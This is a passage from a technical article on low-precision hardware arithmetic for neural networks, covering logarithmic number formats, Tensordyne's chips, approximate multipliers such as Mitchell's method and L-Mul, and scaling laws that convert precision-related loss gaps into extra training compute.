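Here η is the learning rate and g* is the gradient divided by its typical recent size. A weight of 1 and a weight of 0.1 with the same g* now move by the same number of steps. Zhao, Dai and colleagues from NVIDIA, Caltech and Purdue University, including Dally, adapted this optimizer to logarithmic hardware in *LNS-Madam* (2021). They proved that the rounding error of such updates has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the size of the weights, unlike the corresponding limit for gradient descent.

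Even with Madam, 8-bit weights are too coarse for training updates. The researchers used a learning rate of 1/128, so a typical update changes log₂|w| by 1/128. Neighbouring 8-bit values with γ = 8 are 1/8 apart, so the update is only a sixteenth of a step and rounding would erase it. The researchers therefore updated the weights in 16 bits and used 8 bits for the forward and backward passes. This still requires a master copy of the weights, but at half the size of the usual 32-bit copy.

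### The LNS-Madam results

The researchers trained two image-recognition networks from scratch and fine-tuned two pretrained versions of the language model BERT. The figures are accuracy percentages.

| Task | Model | Logarithmic, 8-bit | FP8 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | ResNet-18 | 93.41 | 93.12 | 93.51 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | ResNet-50 | 76.14 | 75.83 | 76.38 |
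| SQuAD (questions about a text) | BERT-Base | 88.13 | 88.07 | 88.36 |
| SQuAD | BERT-Large | 90.75 | 90.54 | 90.80 |
| GLUE (language understanding) | BERT-Base | 88.89 | 88.73 | 88.92 |
| GLUE | BERT-Large | 89.24 | 88.91 | 89.35 |

Logarithmic numbers scored within a quarter of a point of FP32 on every task and slightly above FP8. Their advantage over a good 8-bit integer method was mainly in the weight updates. On ImageNet with 32-bit updates, the integer method scored 76.35% and logarithmic numbers scored 76.23%. With 16-bit updates, the integer method fell to 74.89% and logarithmic numbers to 76.14%.

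With a fixed number of bits, a larger γ gives finer steps but a narrower range. At γ = 32, the largest 8-bit value is only about 16 times the smallest, and ImageNet accuracy fell to 21% when the backward pass used this setting. At γ = 1, training failed altogether.

The energy savings look much larger than the differences in accuracy. Zhao and colleagues estimate that one training step of BERT-Large uses 27.9 millijoules with logarithmic numbers, 63.6 in FP8, 129.7 in 16-bit floating point and 311.6 in FP32. Logarithmic numbers therefore save 91% of the energy compared with FP32 and 56% compared with FP8, and the percentages are nearly the same for the other models.

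These figures come from a simulated design, not a manufactured chip. The researchers extended the MAGNet accelerator, generated its circuits, simulated them at 0.6 volts and multiplied the resulting energy per operation by the number of operations in each model. The estimates seem to cover only the processing elements. Including external memory in the estimates would shrink the saving against FP8, because both formats move 8 bits per number.

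Conversion takes a large part of the remaining energy. The design uses 19.0 femtojoules per operation with the full table of eight constants, and 12.3 with a single constant and a cruder approximation for the rest. So at least 35% of the energy goes to accurate conversion. The cruder version lowered accuracy by only a quarter of a point on ImageNet and SQuAD, but by more than three points on GLUE, from 88.15 to 84.89.

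Removing multipliers probably explains only part of the energy saving over FP8, whose multipliers are only 4 bits wide. The logarithmic design also adds its products as integers, which avoids the energy-intensive shifting in floating-point addition. An 8-bit integer design would avoid this shifting too, but the energy comparison doesn't include one, even though MAGNet already supported 8-bit integers.

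### Adding in the logarithmic domain

A second line of research keeps the running total in logarithmic form as well and approximates the correction term. This removes the conversions but needs a correction for each addition. Sanyal, Beerel and Chugg (2019), in *Neural Network Training with Approximate Logarithmic Computations*, looked up the correction in a table of 20 entries. They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 100 neurons to recognise small images. With 16-bit logarithmic arithmetic, accuracy was 97.2% on handwritten digits and 86.7% on letters, compared with 97.4% and 88.1% in floating point. They caution that the approach is worthwhile only if the logarithmic adder is much simpler than a multiplier.

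Larger networks need a more precise correction. *Bitwidth-Specific Logarithmic Arithmetic for Future Hardware-Accelerated Training* (Hamad, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the correction curve with 16 straight segments and tunes them to the number of bits. The segments' slopes are powers of two, so the circuit can shift instead of multiplying. A 14-bit ResNet-18 reached 43.9% accuracy on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, against 44.5% in FP32. With segments tuned for 11 bits, the same 14-bit network reached only 29.1%.

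Harder tasks also needed more bits. Twelve bits were enough for ResNet-18 on the easier CIFAR-100 images, but lowered accuracy by 5.7 points on TinyImageNet. Eleven bits lowered accuracy by at least 6.7 points in every test. These widths don't include the sign and a flag for zero. Current training methods use only 4 and 8 bits, but they rely on scale factors and wide accumulators, which Hamad and colleagues deliberately left out.

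Their circuit study shows how the saving depends on bit width. It covers single multiply-accumulate units synthesised for a 45 nm process. The widths include the two extra bits.

| Width | Logarithmic (µW) | Integer (µW) | Floating point (µW) | Power saving over integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 bits | 136 | 238 | – | 43% |
| 16 bits | 173 | 318 | 401 | 46% |
| 22 bits | 302 | 649 | – | 54% |

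The saving shrinks as the numbers get shorter, because a multiplier shrinks with the square of the width and the correction circuit doesn't. Almost half of the logic in the logarithmic unit only determines which segment applies. The comparison somewhat favours logarithms, because the integer units produce results twice as wide as their inputs and the logarithmic units don't.

Johnson's *Efficient, arbitrarily high precision hardware logarithmic arithmetic for linear algebra* reports the same trend at much greater bit widths. A related design for a 7 nm process was 2.3 times as energy-efficient as 32-bit floating point and 4.6 times as efficient as 64-bit. Logarithmic arithmetic therefore saves the most energy at precisions that AI has largely stopped using.

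None of these studies trained a large language model. The LNS-Madam paper includes energy projections for GPT models with up to 1 trillion parameters, but no accuracy results for them. Hamad and colleagues left transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, for future work. Testing is slow because GPUs have to emulate the arithmetic. One pass through CIFAR-100 took over an hour.

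### What remains at four bits

FP4 is already close to a logarithmic format. The table compares its positive values with a logarithmic grid that has γ = 2.

| Format | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 0 | 0.5 | – | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Logarithmic, γ = 2 | – | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 2.83 | 4 | 5.66 |

Every nonzero FP4 value lies within about 6% of a value on the logarithmic grid. Switching to logarithms would replace zero with 0.71 and lower the worst-case error between 1 and 4 from 20% to 19%. Keeping zero would mean giving up one of the other values.

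The FP4 multiplier is also already so small that there is little left to remove. From 1 upwards, every FP4 value is a power of two times 1 or 1.5, so every product is a power of two times 1, 1.5 or 2.25. The circuit needs only four one-bit products and a little addition. It could also use the grouping trick from the worked example, with 1, 1.5 and 2.25 as the constants. Binary represents these constants exactly, and multiplying by them takes only shifts and additions, whereas the logarithmic grid needs √2, which the hardware has to round.

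The rough energy split for MAGNet gives an upper limit on the gain. After the width was halved from 8 to 4 bits, arithmetic used about 7 of the remaining 43 units of energy. Eliminating that energy use would improve efficiency 1.2-fold, but logarithms would achieve less because the adders remain. Logarithmic scale factors could still turn NVFP4's multiplication by the block scale into an addition, but this happens only once per block, and MXFP4 already avoids the multiplication.

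There is also no good evidence that logarithmic spacing improves accuracy at 4 bits. When Zhao and colleagues reduced one type of gradient to 4 bits and kept everything else at 8, ImageNet accuracy was 74.23% with logarithms and 74.04% with the integer method. In Ant Group's UFP4 experiments, evenly spaced 4-bit values gave smaller loss gaps than the roughly logarithmic FP4 values.

Dally's slides list a patent application for the logarithmic dot product, but the 4-bit formats that NVIDIA's chips now support are floating-point.

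### Tensordyne's chips

Advocates reply that logarithms make it unnecessary to reduce precision to 4 bits. The start-up Tensordyne says its inference chip, Napier, offers 16-bit precision for the power that other systems need for 4-bit arithmetic. The argument has some force because current models still need arithmetic wider than 4 bits. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 have 4-bit weights but 8-bit activations, and Nemotron 3 Ultra keeps its attention layers in BF16.

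Tensordyne's Napier chip multiplies with logarithms and adds with ordinary numbers, so it has to convert between the two. *Tensordyne makes a big bet on log math to beat Nvidia* (Mann, 2026) reports that the company judged lookup tables too large for this. The chip instead converts numbers with a simple approximation and then corrects the error section by section. Tensordyne says the remaining error is below 0.08%, close to that of 16-bit floating point, and that its arithmetic takes a third of the usual chip area and a fifth of the power.

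Tensordyne, then called Recogni, built an earlier 7 nm chip that used the approximation without the correction. The company says the chip was 7 to 30 times as energy-efficient as competing chips in outside case studies. But models had to be retrained to tolerate the error, and the company considers retraining too expensive for today's largest models. The correction is meant to let Napier run those models without retraining. Tensordyne says it has checked this by emulating Napier's arithmetic exactly on models up to the size of Kimi K3, but its white paper gives no accuracy scores.

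The claim about power holds for 8-bit arithmetic at peak rates. The table compares Tensordyne's specifications for a full 288-chip rack with those of NVIDIA's eight-chip B200 server.

| System | Format | Peak rate (PFLOPS) | Power (kW) | Trillion operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Napier rack | FP8 | 608 | 120 | 5.1 |
| B200 server | FP8 | 36 | 14.3 | 2.5 |
| B200 server | FP4 | 72 | 14.3 | 5.0 |

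Napier in FP8 is about as efficient as the B200 in FP4 and twice as efficient as the B200 in FP8. Part of that lead comes from its newer 3 nm manufacturing process. Napier supports FP4 only for weights, so a model that also works well with 4-bit activations would gain little by switching from the B200.

Tensordyne makes much bolder claims about whole systems. Telkom University's *Tensordyne claims massive speed and power improvement over Nvidia* (2026), a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article, reports the company's claim that 72 Napier chips would run large models four times as fast as a 72-chip NVIDIA GB300 system while using a fifth of the power. That would be a 20-fold gain in energy efficiency. More efficient arithmetic can't explain most of this gain, since 72 Napier chips have less than half the peak FP8 rate of the 72 B300 GPUs in the NVIDIA system.

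The rest would have to come from memory, networking and better use of the hardware. Tensordyne calculates that the B300 reaches only a little over 10% of its peak rate when it reads prompts for the model DeepSeek-R1. If so, keeping the arithmetic units busy matters more than making them more efficient, and advocates argue that small logarithmic circuits help by leaving room for more memory. Napier has 256 megabytes of fast on-chip memory, and *Tensordyne Napier*, from the chip analysis site xpu.pub, also attributes this to the area that logarithms free up. But the on-chip memory of 72 chips totals only 18 gigabytes, while a model with 2 trillion parameters takes about 1,000 gigabytes in 4 bits. The weights still have to come from external memory, which Napier reads at 4.7 terabytes per second, slower than a B200.

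All of Napier's performance figures come from modelling and simulation, because the chip was still in fabrication when Tensordyne published them. The company plans to start selling complete systems in the second half of 2027, when they will compete with NVIDIA's Rubin generation rather than the Blackwell chips in these comparisons.

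## Approximate multipliers

Approximate multipliers work with ordinary number formats, so they don't need the conversions that logarithmic numbers require. Their value depends on how much circuitry a designer can remove before a network's accuracy suffers.

### How an exact multiplier works

To multiply 11 by 13 (1011 by 1101 in binary), an exact multiplier forms a shifted copy of 1011 for each 1 in 1101. The copies are 11, 44 and 88, which add up to 143.

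An 8-bit multiplier has eight such rows, with 64 bits in 15 columns, and adding them is most of the work. *A Survey on Approximate Multiplier Designs for Energy Efficiency* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method, a tree of small circuits that dates from 1964. A full adder counts the ones among three bits of a column and writes the count as one bit in that column and one in the next, so full adders across the columns turn three rows into two. Repeating this reduces eight rows to six, four, three and then two, which an ordinary adder combines. Larger circuits called 4-2 compressors turn four rows into two, so they reduce eight rows to two in only two steps.

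### Where designers cut

Truncation leaves out the rightmost columns of partial-product bits, which are worth the least. Dropping the lowest seven columns of an 8-bit multiplier removes 28 of the 64 bits. The product is then at most 769 too small, about 1% of the largest possible product. A related method, perforation, leaves out whole rows.

Inexact compressors keep all the bits but sometimes miscount them. *OpenACMv2* (2026) uses these compressors only in the lower half of the columns, where errors matter least. Even with this restriction, choosing one of eight circuits for each of nine positions gives 134 million possible designs.

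Another method shortens the inputs to their leading bits. For 182 × 93, or 10110110 × 01011101 in binary, the four bits starting at the first 1 are 1011 in both numbers, which is 11 in decimal. A 4-bit multiplier computes 11 × 11 = 121, and the hardware shifts the result left seven places to get 15,488. The exact product is 16,926, so the error is 8.5%. In effect, the circuit converts each integer to a short floating-point number before multiplying.

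Evolutionary programs can also search for designs by making random changes to a circuit's gates and wires and keeping the smaller circuits whose errors stay within a set limit. EvoApproxLib is the best-known collection of such circuits. *Genetic Programming with Transformer-Based Mutation for Approximate Circuit Design* (2026) used 39,699 of its unsigned 8-bit multipliers to train a model that proposes better changes. *TRAM* (2026) trains the multiplier's structure together with the neural network that will use it.

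### Mitchell's method

The oldest approach, which Mitchell published in 1962, replaces multiplication with the addition of approximate logarithms. Any positive number can be written as 2^e × (1 + x), where x is between 0 and 1. Its base-2 logarithm is e + log₂(1 + x), which Mitchell's method approximates as e + x. The approximation is exact at x = 0 and x = 1 and slightly too low in between.

For 3 × 3, the steps are:

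1. Write 3 as 2¹ × 1.5, so e = 1 and x = 0.5.
2. Approximate log₂ 3 as 1.5. The true value is 1.585.
3. Add the two logarithms: 1.5 + 1.5 = 3.
4. Convert back: 2³ = 8.

The correct answer is 9, so the error is 11%, which is the worst case for this method. If the fractions are spread evenly, the average error is about 4%.

The method is especially simple for floating-point numbers, which already store e and x side by side. To multiply two of them, the hardware can add their bit patterns as integers and subtract a constant for the exponent bias.

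### Why bias matters more than spread

Researchers describe a multiplier's errors with several measures, which can be illustrated with a well-known 2-bit design. It multiplies correctly except that 3 × 3 gives 7 instead of 9, so the result fits in three bits instead of four.

| Measure | Meaning | Value for the 2-bit design |
|---|---|---|
| Error probability | Share of input pairs with a wrong product | 1/16, or 6.25% |
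| Worst-case error | Largest error for any pair | 2 |
| Mean error (bias) | Average error, with its sign | 0.125 too small |
| Mean relative error | Average size of the error as a share of the correct product | 1.4% |
| Standard deviation (spread) | How much the error varies around its mean | 0.48 |

Neural networks add up thousands of products, so what matters is how the errors combine. If each product has a mean error μ and a standard deviation σ, and the errors are independent, a dot product of length k has

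mean error = k × μ, standard deviation = √k × σ

Suppose each product is 1 too small on average, and the error has a standard deviation of 10. In a sum of 100 products, the bias and the standard deviation are both 100. In a sum of 4,096 products, the bias is 4,096 but the standard deviation is only 640.

Mitchell's method never overestimates a product's magnitude, so its errors are biased. When a dot product has both positive and negative terms, these errors partly cancel, and the remaining error mainly shrinks the total. A later layer that rescales its inputs can correct uniform shrinkage, but not the error that varies from product to product.

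### Correcting the errors

The simplest remedy is to add a constant equal to the average error. This removes the bias but not the spread.

Retraining lets the network adapt to both. The software imitates the multiplier by looking up each product in a table of 256 × 256 entries, and retraining adjusts the weights until the network works well with those wrong products. In *AxMoE* (Shende, Traiola and Ananthanarayanan, 2026), this took three to five times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. One pass through 100,000 small images took 45–50 minutes for a network with 22 million parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter language model is about 370 times as large.

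The control-variate correction avoids retraining by estimating the error while the chip runs. *Leveraging Highly Approximated Multipliers in DNN Inference* (Zervakis, Frustaci and colleagues, 2025) applies it to several designs, including perforation. With perforation, leaving out the lowest two rows has the same effect as setting the last two bits of each activation to zero, so the error of each product is the weight times the value of the dropped bits. Calculating this error exactly would take as much work as the multiplier saved, so the hardware adds up the dropped bits and multiplies the total once by the average weight.

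| Weight | Activation | Dropped bits | Exact product | Approximate product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 70 | 40 |
| 12 | 13 | 1 | 156 | 144 |
| 14 | 6 | 2 | 84 | 56 |
| Total | | 6 | 310 | 240 |

The average weight is 12, so the correction is 12 × 6 = 72. Adding it raises the approximate total from 240 to 312, which is 2 away from the exact answer. On average, the correction removes the bias, and it also reduces the spread when the weights are close to their average.

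### Results on image networks

The table shows how much 8-bit approximate multipliers reduced power and accuracy. Shende and colleagues used circuits from EvoApproxLib and retrained for five passes through the data. Their power savings are for the multipliers alone. Zervakis and colleagues used the control-variate correction without retraining, and their power savings are for a whole grid of multipliers and adders, simulated for a 14 nm process.

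| Study | Networks | Dataset | Power saved | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shende and colleagues | ResNet-20 | CIFAR-100 | 29% | 0.3 |
| | VGG11 | CIFAR-100 | 29% | 0.1 |
| | VGG19 | CIFAR-100 | 29% | 0.7 |
| | ViT-Small | Tiny ImageNet | 53% | 6.5 |
| Zervakis and colleagues | Six networks, one row dropped | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 28–29% | 0.2 |
| | Six networks, two rows dropped | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 35% | 0.9 |
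| | Six networks, three rows dropped | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 45% | 6.0 |

Approximate multipliers can save about 30% of power with little loss of accuracy, but saving around 50% reduces accuracy a lot. The abstract of the control-variate study reports a 45% power reduction with less than 1% average accuracy loss, but the averages in its results show a 6% loss at that reduction. Chip area shrinks less than power does. Perforation saved 10% of the area on average, because the correction needs extra registers, and truncation saved 31%.

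A multiplier's error probability doesn't predict how well retraining will work. The VGG networks didn't recover with one EvoApproxLib circuit that saves only 8% of the power and gives wrong products for 81% of input pairs. They did recover with the circuit that saves 29%, which is wrong for 75% of pairs. The lower error rate alone doesn't explain the difference, because one version of VGG19 scored 2% with the first circuit but 58% with another that is wrong for 93% of pairs.

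Some of the largest reported savings come from tests on the easiest tasks. *Power-efficient Approximate Multipliers for Classification Tasks in Neural Networks* (2025) presents an inexact compressor that cuts power by up to 56% compared with an exact multiplier. A small network using it recognised 95.54% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. LeNet-5, a 1990s network design, reached up to 81.27% on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers from street photographs. Both results are comparable to those with an exact multiplier, but they are little evidence of how well a large language model would perform with an approximate one.

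*Toward Approximate Computing for Deep Learning in Embedded Systems* (2025) reviews 51 studies published between January 2019 and May 2025. The studies most often used the CIFAR-10 and MNIST datasets, the ResNet-50 and LeNet networks, and a 45 nm manufacturing process.

### L-Mul

The best-known proposal for language models is L-Mul. Luo and Sun (2024) say in *Addition is All You Need for Energy-efficient Language Models* that it could reduce the energy needed for single multiplications by 95% and for dot products by 80%. Both work at BitEnergy AI, which has applied for a patent on the method.

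L-Mul is Mitchell's method plus a constant. For two numbers with fractions x and y, the exact product of the mantissas is

(1 + x)(1 + y) = 1 + x + y + xy

L-Mul replaces xy, the only term that needs a multiplier, with a fixed value, which is 1/8 for mantissas of 3 or 4 bits and 1/16 for longer ones. The hardware adds the two bit patterns as integers and adjusts the result by a constant that accounts for both this value and the exponent bias. With 3-bit mantissas, 3 × 3 comes out as 9, but 1 × 1 comes out as 1.125. The errors now go in both directions, so their average is closer to zero.

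The claimed savings are based on Horowitz's 45 nm energy figures and depend heavily on the baseline. The last row of the table applies the same method to FP8, using Luo and Sun's own estimates for an FP8 multiplication and a 16-bit L-Mul.

| Baseline | Exact multiply and add (pJ) | L-Mul and add (pJ) | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 3.7 + 0.9 = 4.6 | 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 | 78% |
| 16-bit floating point | 1.1 + 0.4 = 1.5 | 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45 | 70% |
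| FP8 with an FP32 accumulator | 0.25 to 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.15 to 1.3 | 0.06 + 0.9 = 0.96 | 17–26% |

The 80% figure is therefore a comparison with FP32, which large models no longer use for most multiplications. In FP8, addition uses most of the energy, and L-Mul doesn't change the addition. The estimates also leave out memory and control. If arithmetic takes 29% of a processing element's energy, as in the MAGNet accelerator, cutting arithmetic energy by 17–26% saves only 5–8% of the element's total.

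The accuracy results are good but cover only part of the model. Most tests used L-Mul only inside attention and left the linear layers exact, although linear layers usually account for most of the computation. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 74.00% on five commonsense reasoning tests with L-Mul, compared with 74.24% in BF16 and 73.40% with attention in FP8. The L-Mul version seems to have used 16-bit inputs, which require twice as much memory traffic as FP8. With inputs cut to 3 mantissa bits, as in FP8, Llama scored 68.12% on the knowledge test MMLU with L-Mul and 68.16% with exact FP8 multiplication.

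One experiment did replace every multiplication. After fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, Gemma 2 2B solved 37.9% of them with L-Mul and 36.1% with FP8. But both versions kept their running totals in FP8, which is far less precise than normal practice, and the comparison includes no BF16 version. Nobody had built a chip for L-Mul when the paper appeared, and ordinary GPUs can simulate it but gain nothing from it.

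### A test on larger language models

*AxCore* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides a stronger test. It presents a design that uses Mitchell's method to multiply 4-bit weights by 16-bit activations, and applies it to all the linear layers of models with up to 70 billion parameters. The table shows the perplexity (lower is better) of OPT-6.7B, an older open model, on Wikipedia text.

| Arithmetic | Perplexity |
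|---|---|
| 16-bit weights, exact | 10.86 |
| FP4 weights, exact | 11.10 |
| FP4 weights, Mitchell's method | 11.83 |
| With a fix for the value 0.5 | 11.45 |
| With a constant correction as well | 11.14 |
| With the best of three FP4 variants for each block | 11.01 |

The value 0.5 needs a fix because FP4 stores it without the leading 1 that Mitchell's method assumes. The last step would probably help an exact multiplier too, so the fair comparison is 11.14 with 11.10. For the 13- and 30-billion-parameter models, the corrected method did slightly better than exact FP4. A language model can therefore work with approximate multiplication, given suitable corrections.

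AxCore's energy savings are less impressive. Zou and colleagues compared it with FIGNA, an exact design that multiplies 4-bit integers by 16-bit activations and gives almost the same perplexity. In simulations of a 28 nm process, AxCore fitted 1.7 times as much computing power into the same area. Across several number formats, it performed an average of 1.4 times as many operations per joule. But when buffers, external memory and static energy were included, FIGNA used only 1.1 times as much energy as AxCore. Some of AxCore's advantage may come from its narrower accumulators, since the exact designs accumulated in FP32.

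### Approximate 8-bit or exact 6-bit

An approximate 8-bit multiplier is worth building only if it beats an exact multiplier with fewer bits. An exact multiplier computes 64 one-bit products for 8-bit inputs, 49 for 7-bit inputs and 36 for 6-bit inputs. Exact 7-bit and 6-bit multipliers should therefore use about 23% and 44% less energy than an exact 8-bit multiplier. These savings are similar to those of the approximate designs, and shorter numbers also reduce memory traffic.

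The table applies this to the MAGNet energy split, with 29 units for arithmetic and 71 for buffers. It treats all the arithmetic energy as multiplication, which makes every option look better. The last column assumes that 55 of the 71 buffer units hold running totals, as in one version of MAGNet, and that these don't shrink.

| Multiplier | Energy for arithmetic | Gain if all buffers shrink with the inputs | Gain if running totals keep their width |
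|---|---|---|---|
| Exact 8-bit | 29.0 | 1.00× | 1.00× |
| Approximate 8-bit, 29% saving | 20.5 | 1.09× | 1.09× |
| Approximate 8-bit, 53% saving | 13.7 | 1.18× | 1.18× |
| Exact 7-bit | 22.2 | 1.19× | 1.10× |
| Exact 6-bit | 16.3 | 1.44× | 1.20× |

Even under the less favourable assumption, exact 7-bit arithmetic matches the first approximate design and exact 6-bit arithmetic matches the second. Counting external memory would favour the shorter numbers even more.

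Dropping two rows, as in the control-variate study, is the same as using 6-bit activations. With 8-bit weights and a correction, this lowered accuracy by 0.9 points without retraining. Ordinary quantization would probably do better, because it rounds to the nearest value instead of always rounding down. With the 53% saving, ViT-Small lost 6.5 points even after retraining. However, the two studies used different networks and datasets, and neither directly tested exact multipliers with fewer bits.

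Approximate multipliers can still be useful where the word length is hard to change. Memories and software handle 8-bit numbers more easily than 6- or 7-bit ones, and a small device that keeps all its weights on the chip gains less from shorter numbers. But current AI chips already support 4-bit formats, which leave little to approximate. In FP4, Mitchell's method gives the exact product of any two nonzero mantissas except 1.5 × 1.5, where it gives 2 instead of 2.25.

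At such short widths, the accumulator is a better target than the multiplier. *Accumulator-Aware Post-Training Quantization* (2024) cites a design with 3-bit by 1-bit multipliers in which 32-bit accumulation used nearly 75% of the power of each multiply-accumulate unit. Narrowing the accumulator to 8 bits cut the power by up to a factor of three. *MIAO* (2026) automates the choice of widths for block-scaled formats. The user sets a limit on perplexity, and the program searches for efficient product and accumulator widths that keep the model within it.

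### Obstacles in data-centre chips

Large chip makers have so far exploited the error tolerance of neural networks in other ways. *Approximate Computing Survey, Part II* (Leon, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) cites accelerators from Google, IBM and Samsung that use lower precision and fewer computations.

One obstacle is that an approximate multiplier's errors are fixed when the chip is made. With number formats, an operator can run one layer in FP4 and a more sensitive one in BF16, then choose differently for the next model. A chip with only approximate multipliers would impose the same errors on every model for years, and some models might fail badly. In Shende and colleagues' tests without retraining, a multiplier that saved just 3.5% of the power pushed all the mixture-of-experts versions of the VGG networks below 20% accuracy. Retraining might restore their accuracy, but a cloud provider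 often can't retrain its customers' models.

Designers can restore some flexibility by using multipliers whose accuracy software can adjust, but the extra circuits use up part of the saving. Zervakis and colleagues point out that some of these designs store a setting for each weight or group of weights, which makes the model considerably larger.

Reproducibility is another concern, because the same model would give different results on chips with different approximate multipliers. Exact hardware isn't perfectly reproducible either, since floating-point sums can change slightly with the order of the additions. An approximate multiplier always gives the same product for the same inputs, so a table of 65,536 entries can reproduce an 8-bit multiplier exactly. But checking a large model's output on another chip would require slow emulation.

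Engineers can test every input pair of an 8-bit approximate multiplier against its intended outputs, and design tools can guarantee a limit on its error. Neither shows how accurate a model will be after billions of slightly wrong products, so each model needs its own accuracy test. Quantized models need such tests too, but existing GPUs can run those tests at full speed before anyone commits to a new chip.

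## Converting lost accuracy into extra compute

If 4-bit training runs 1.6 times as fast as 8-bit training but ends at a slightly higher loss, the developer has to train a larger model or train for longer to get an equally good one, which reduces the saving. The net gain is the speedup divided by the factor by which training compute must grow to close the loss gap. If that factor is 1.2, a speedup of 1.6 leaves a net gain of 1.33. If it is 1.75, the net gain is 0.91, so 4-bit training takes longer than 8-bit training to reach the same loss.

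### How loss falls with compute

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, for how the loss falls as models and datasets grow. The best known is the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols on the right are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite data.

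Training compute C is about 6 × N × D, so a fixed budget forces a choice between a larger model and more data. With the best choice for each budget, the law simplifies to

L − E = k / C^s, where s = αβ/(α + β)

and k is another constant. The published exponents are α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which give s ≈ 0.154. Doubling the compute therefore removes only about 10% of the loss above the floor.

### From a loss gap to a compute factor

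Suppose a low-precision run ends with a loss gap g, so its loss is L(1 + g) instead of L. Its loss above the floor is then L − E + gL. If extra compute shrinks this amount at the usual rate, the compute-equivalent cost is

m = (1 + gL/(L − E))^(1/s)

A model with a loss of 1.9 is 0.21 above the published floor of 1.69. If approximate arithmetic raises the loss by 1%, it adds 0.019, or 9% of 0.21. Loss above the floor scales as compute to the power −s, and 1/s is about 6.5, so closing that gap takes 1.09^6.5, or roughly 1.75, times the compute. Closing a gap of 0.3% takes about 1.2 times the compute, and closing a gap of 1.5% takes about 2.3 times.

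Closing even a small gap in loss takes a lot of extra compute. Training can only reduce the part of the loss above the floor, so a gap of 1% of the total loss is a much larger share of that part. The reducible part also falls very slowly as compute increases.

### How much depends on the floor

The floor can't be measured directly, so it has to be estimated by fitting the law to data. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a program starts from a grid of 4,500 combinations of the five constants, adjusts each combination to improve its fit, and keeps the best one. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the optimizer in the original Chinchilla fit had stopped too early and that rounding the published constants had biased the law's predictions. An uncertainty as small as the one reported would have required over 600,000 experiments, but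 Hoffmann and colleagues probably ran fewer than 500.

If the floor were 1.8 and the exponent stayed the same, closing the 1% gap in the example would take 3.1 times the compute instead of 1.75 times. But a refit usually changes the exponent too. The table shows three fits to overlapping sets of runs, all from the Quartet experiment, with models of 30 to 200 million parameters. The first fit comes from *Quartet* (Castro, Panferov and colleagues, 2025), and the other two come from *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, 2026).

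| Fit | Floor | Exponent on compute | Cost of a 1% gap at loss 3.2 | Cost of a 1% gap at loss 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castro and colleagues | 1.35 | 0.077 | 1.25× | 1.5× |
| Kim and colleagues, without the largest models | 1.65 | 0.094 | 1.24× | 2.2× |
| Kim and colleagues, without the longest runs | 1.76 | 0.102 | 1.24× | 3.6× |

At a loss of 3.2, which is typical of these small models, the three fits agree almost perfectly because the fits with higher floors also have larger exponents. At a loss of 1.9, far outside the data, they differ by more than a factor of two. The conversion is therefore fairly reliable for models about the size of those used to fit the law, but unreliable for the largest models, where most of the money is spent.

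The choice of scaling-law formula adds to the uncertainty. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative to the Chinchilla formula. On one set of runs, the Chinchilla formula's errors in predicting larger models were about three times as large as the new formula's, but the errors were nearly equal in the most distant extrapolations.

### Kumar's law for precision

Some scaling laws include the number of bits directly. The first influential one came from Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*. They trained 465 models with 30 to 220 million parameters on up to 26 billion tokens. In some runs they rounded weights, activations and attention to integers of 3 to 12 bits, and in others they kept 16 bits. They rounded only in the forward pass.

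Their law treats low precision as a loss of parameters. A model with N parameters trained in P bits performs like a higher-precision model with

effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

where γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The cube is there because weights, activations and attention each contribute one such factor. Kumar and colleagues also assumed that the cost of an operation is proportional to its bits, so the best width is the one with the most effective parameters per unit of cost. They put it at 7 to 8 bits for any compute budget, and warned that going below 4 bits would require models more than four times as large. Setting γ to 4 roughly reproduces both claims:

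| Width | Effective parameters | Cost per operation | Effective parameters ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 95% | 1 | 0.95 |
| 8 bits | 65% | 1/2 | 1.29 |
| 6 bits | 47% | 3/8 | 1.25 |
| 4 bits | 25% | 1/4 | 1.01 |

Kumar and colleagues checked the trend with floating-point models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. The best width was again near 7 to 8 bits, but 4-bit floating point did noticeably better than the integer law predicted.

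Later work has kept the idea of effective parameters but not the claim that 7 to 8 bits is the best width. *QuEST* (2025) used a better rounding method in the forward pass and found the best trade-off at around 4 bits, slightly ahead of 3 bits and clearly ahead of anything higher. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports that its low-precision results deviated significantly from Kumar's law, and adds exponent bits, mantissa bits and block size to the formula. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) still uses effective parameters, but only for rounded weights. The best width seems to depend on the rounding method, so the earlier estimate probably reflected the methods of 2024.

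### Quartet's two efficiencies

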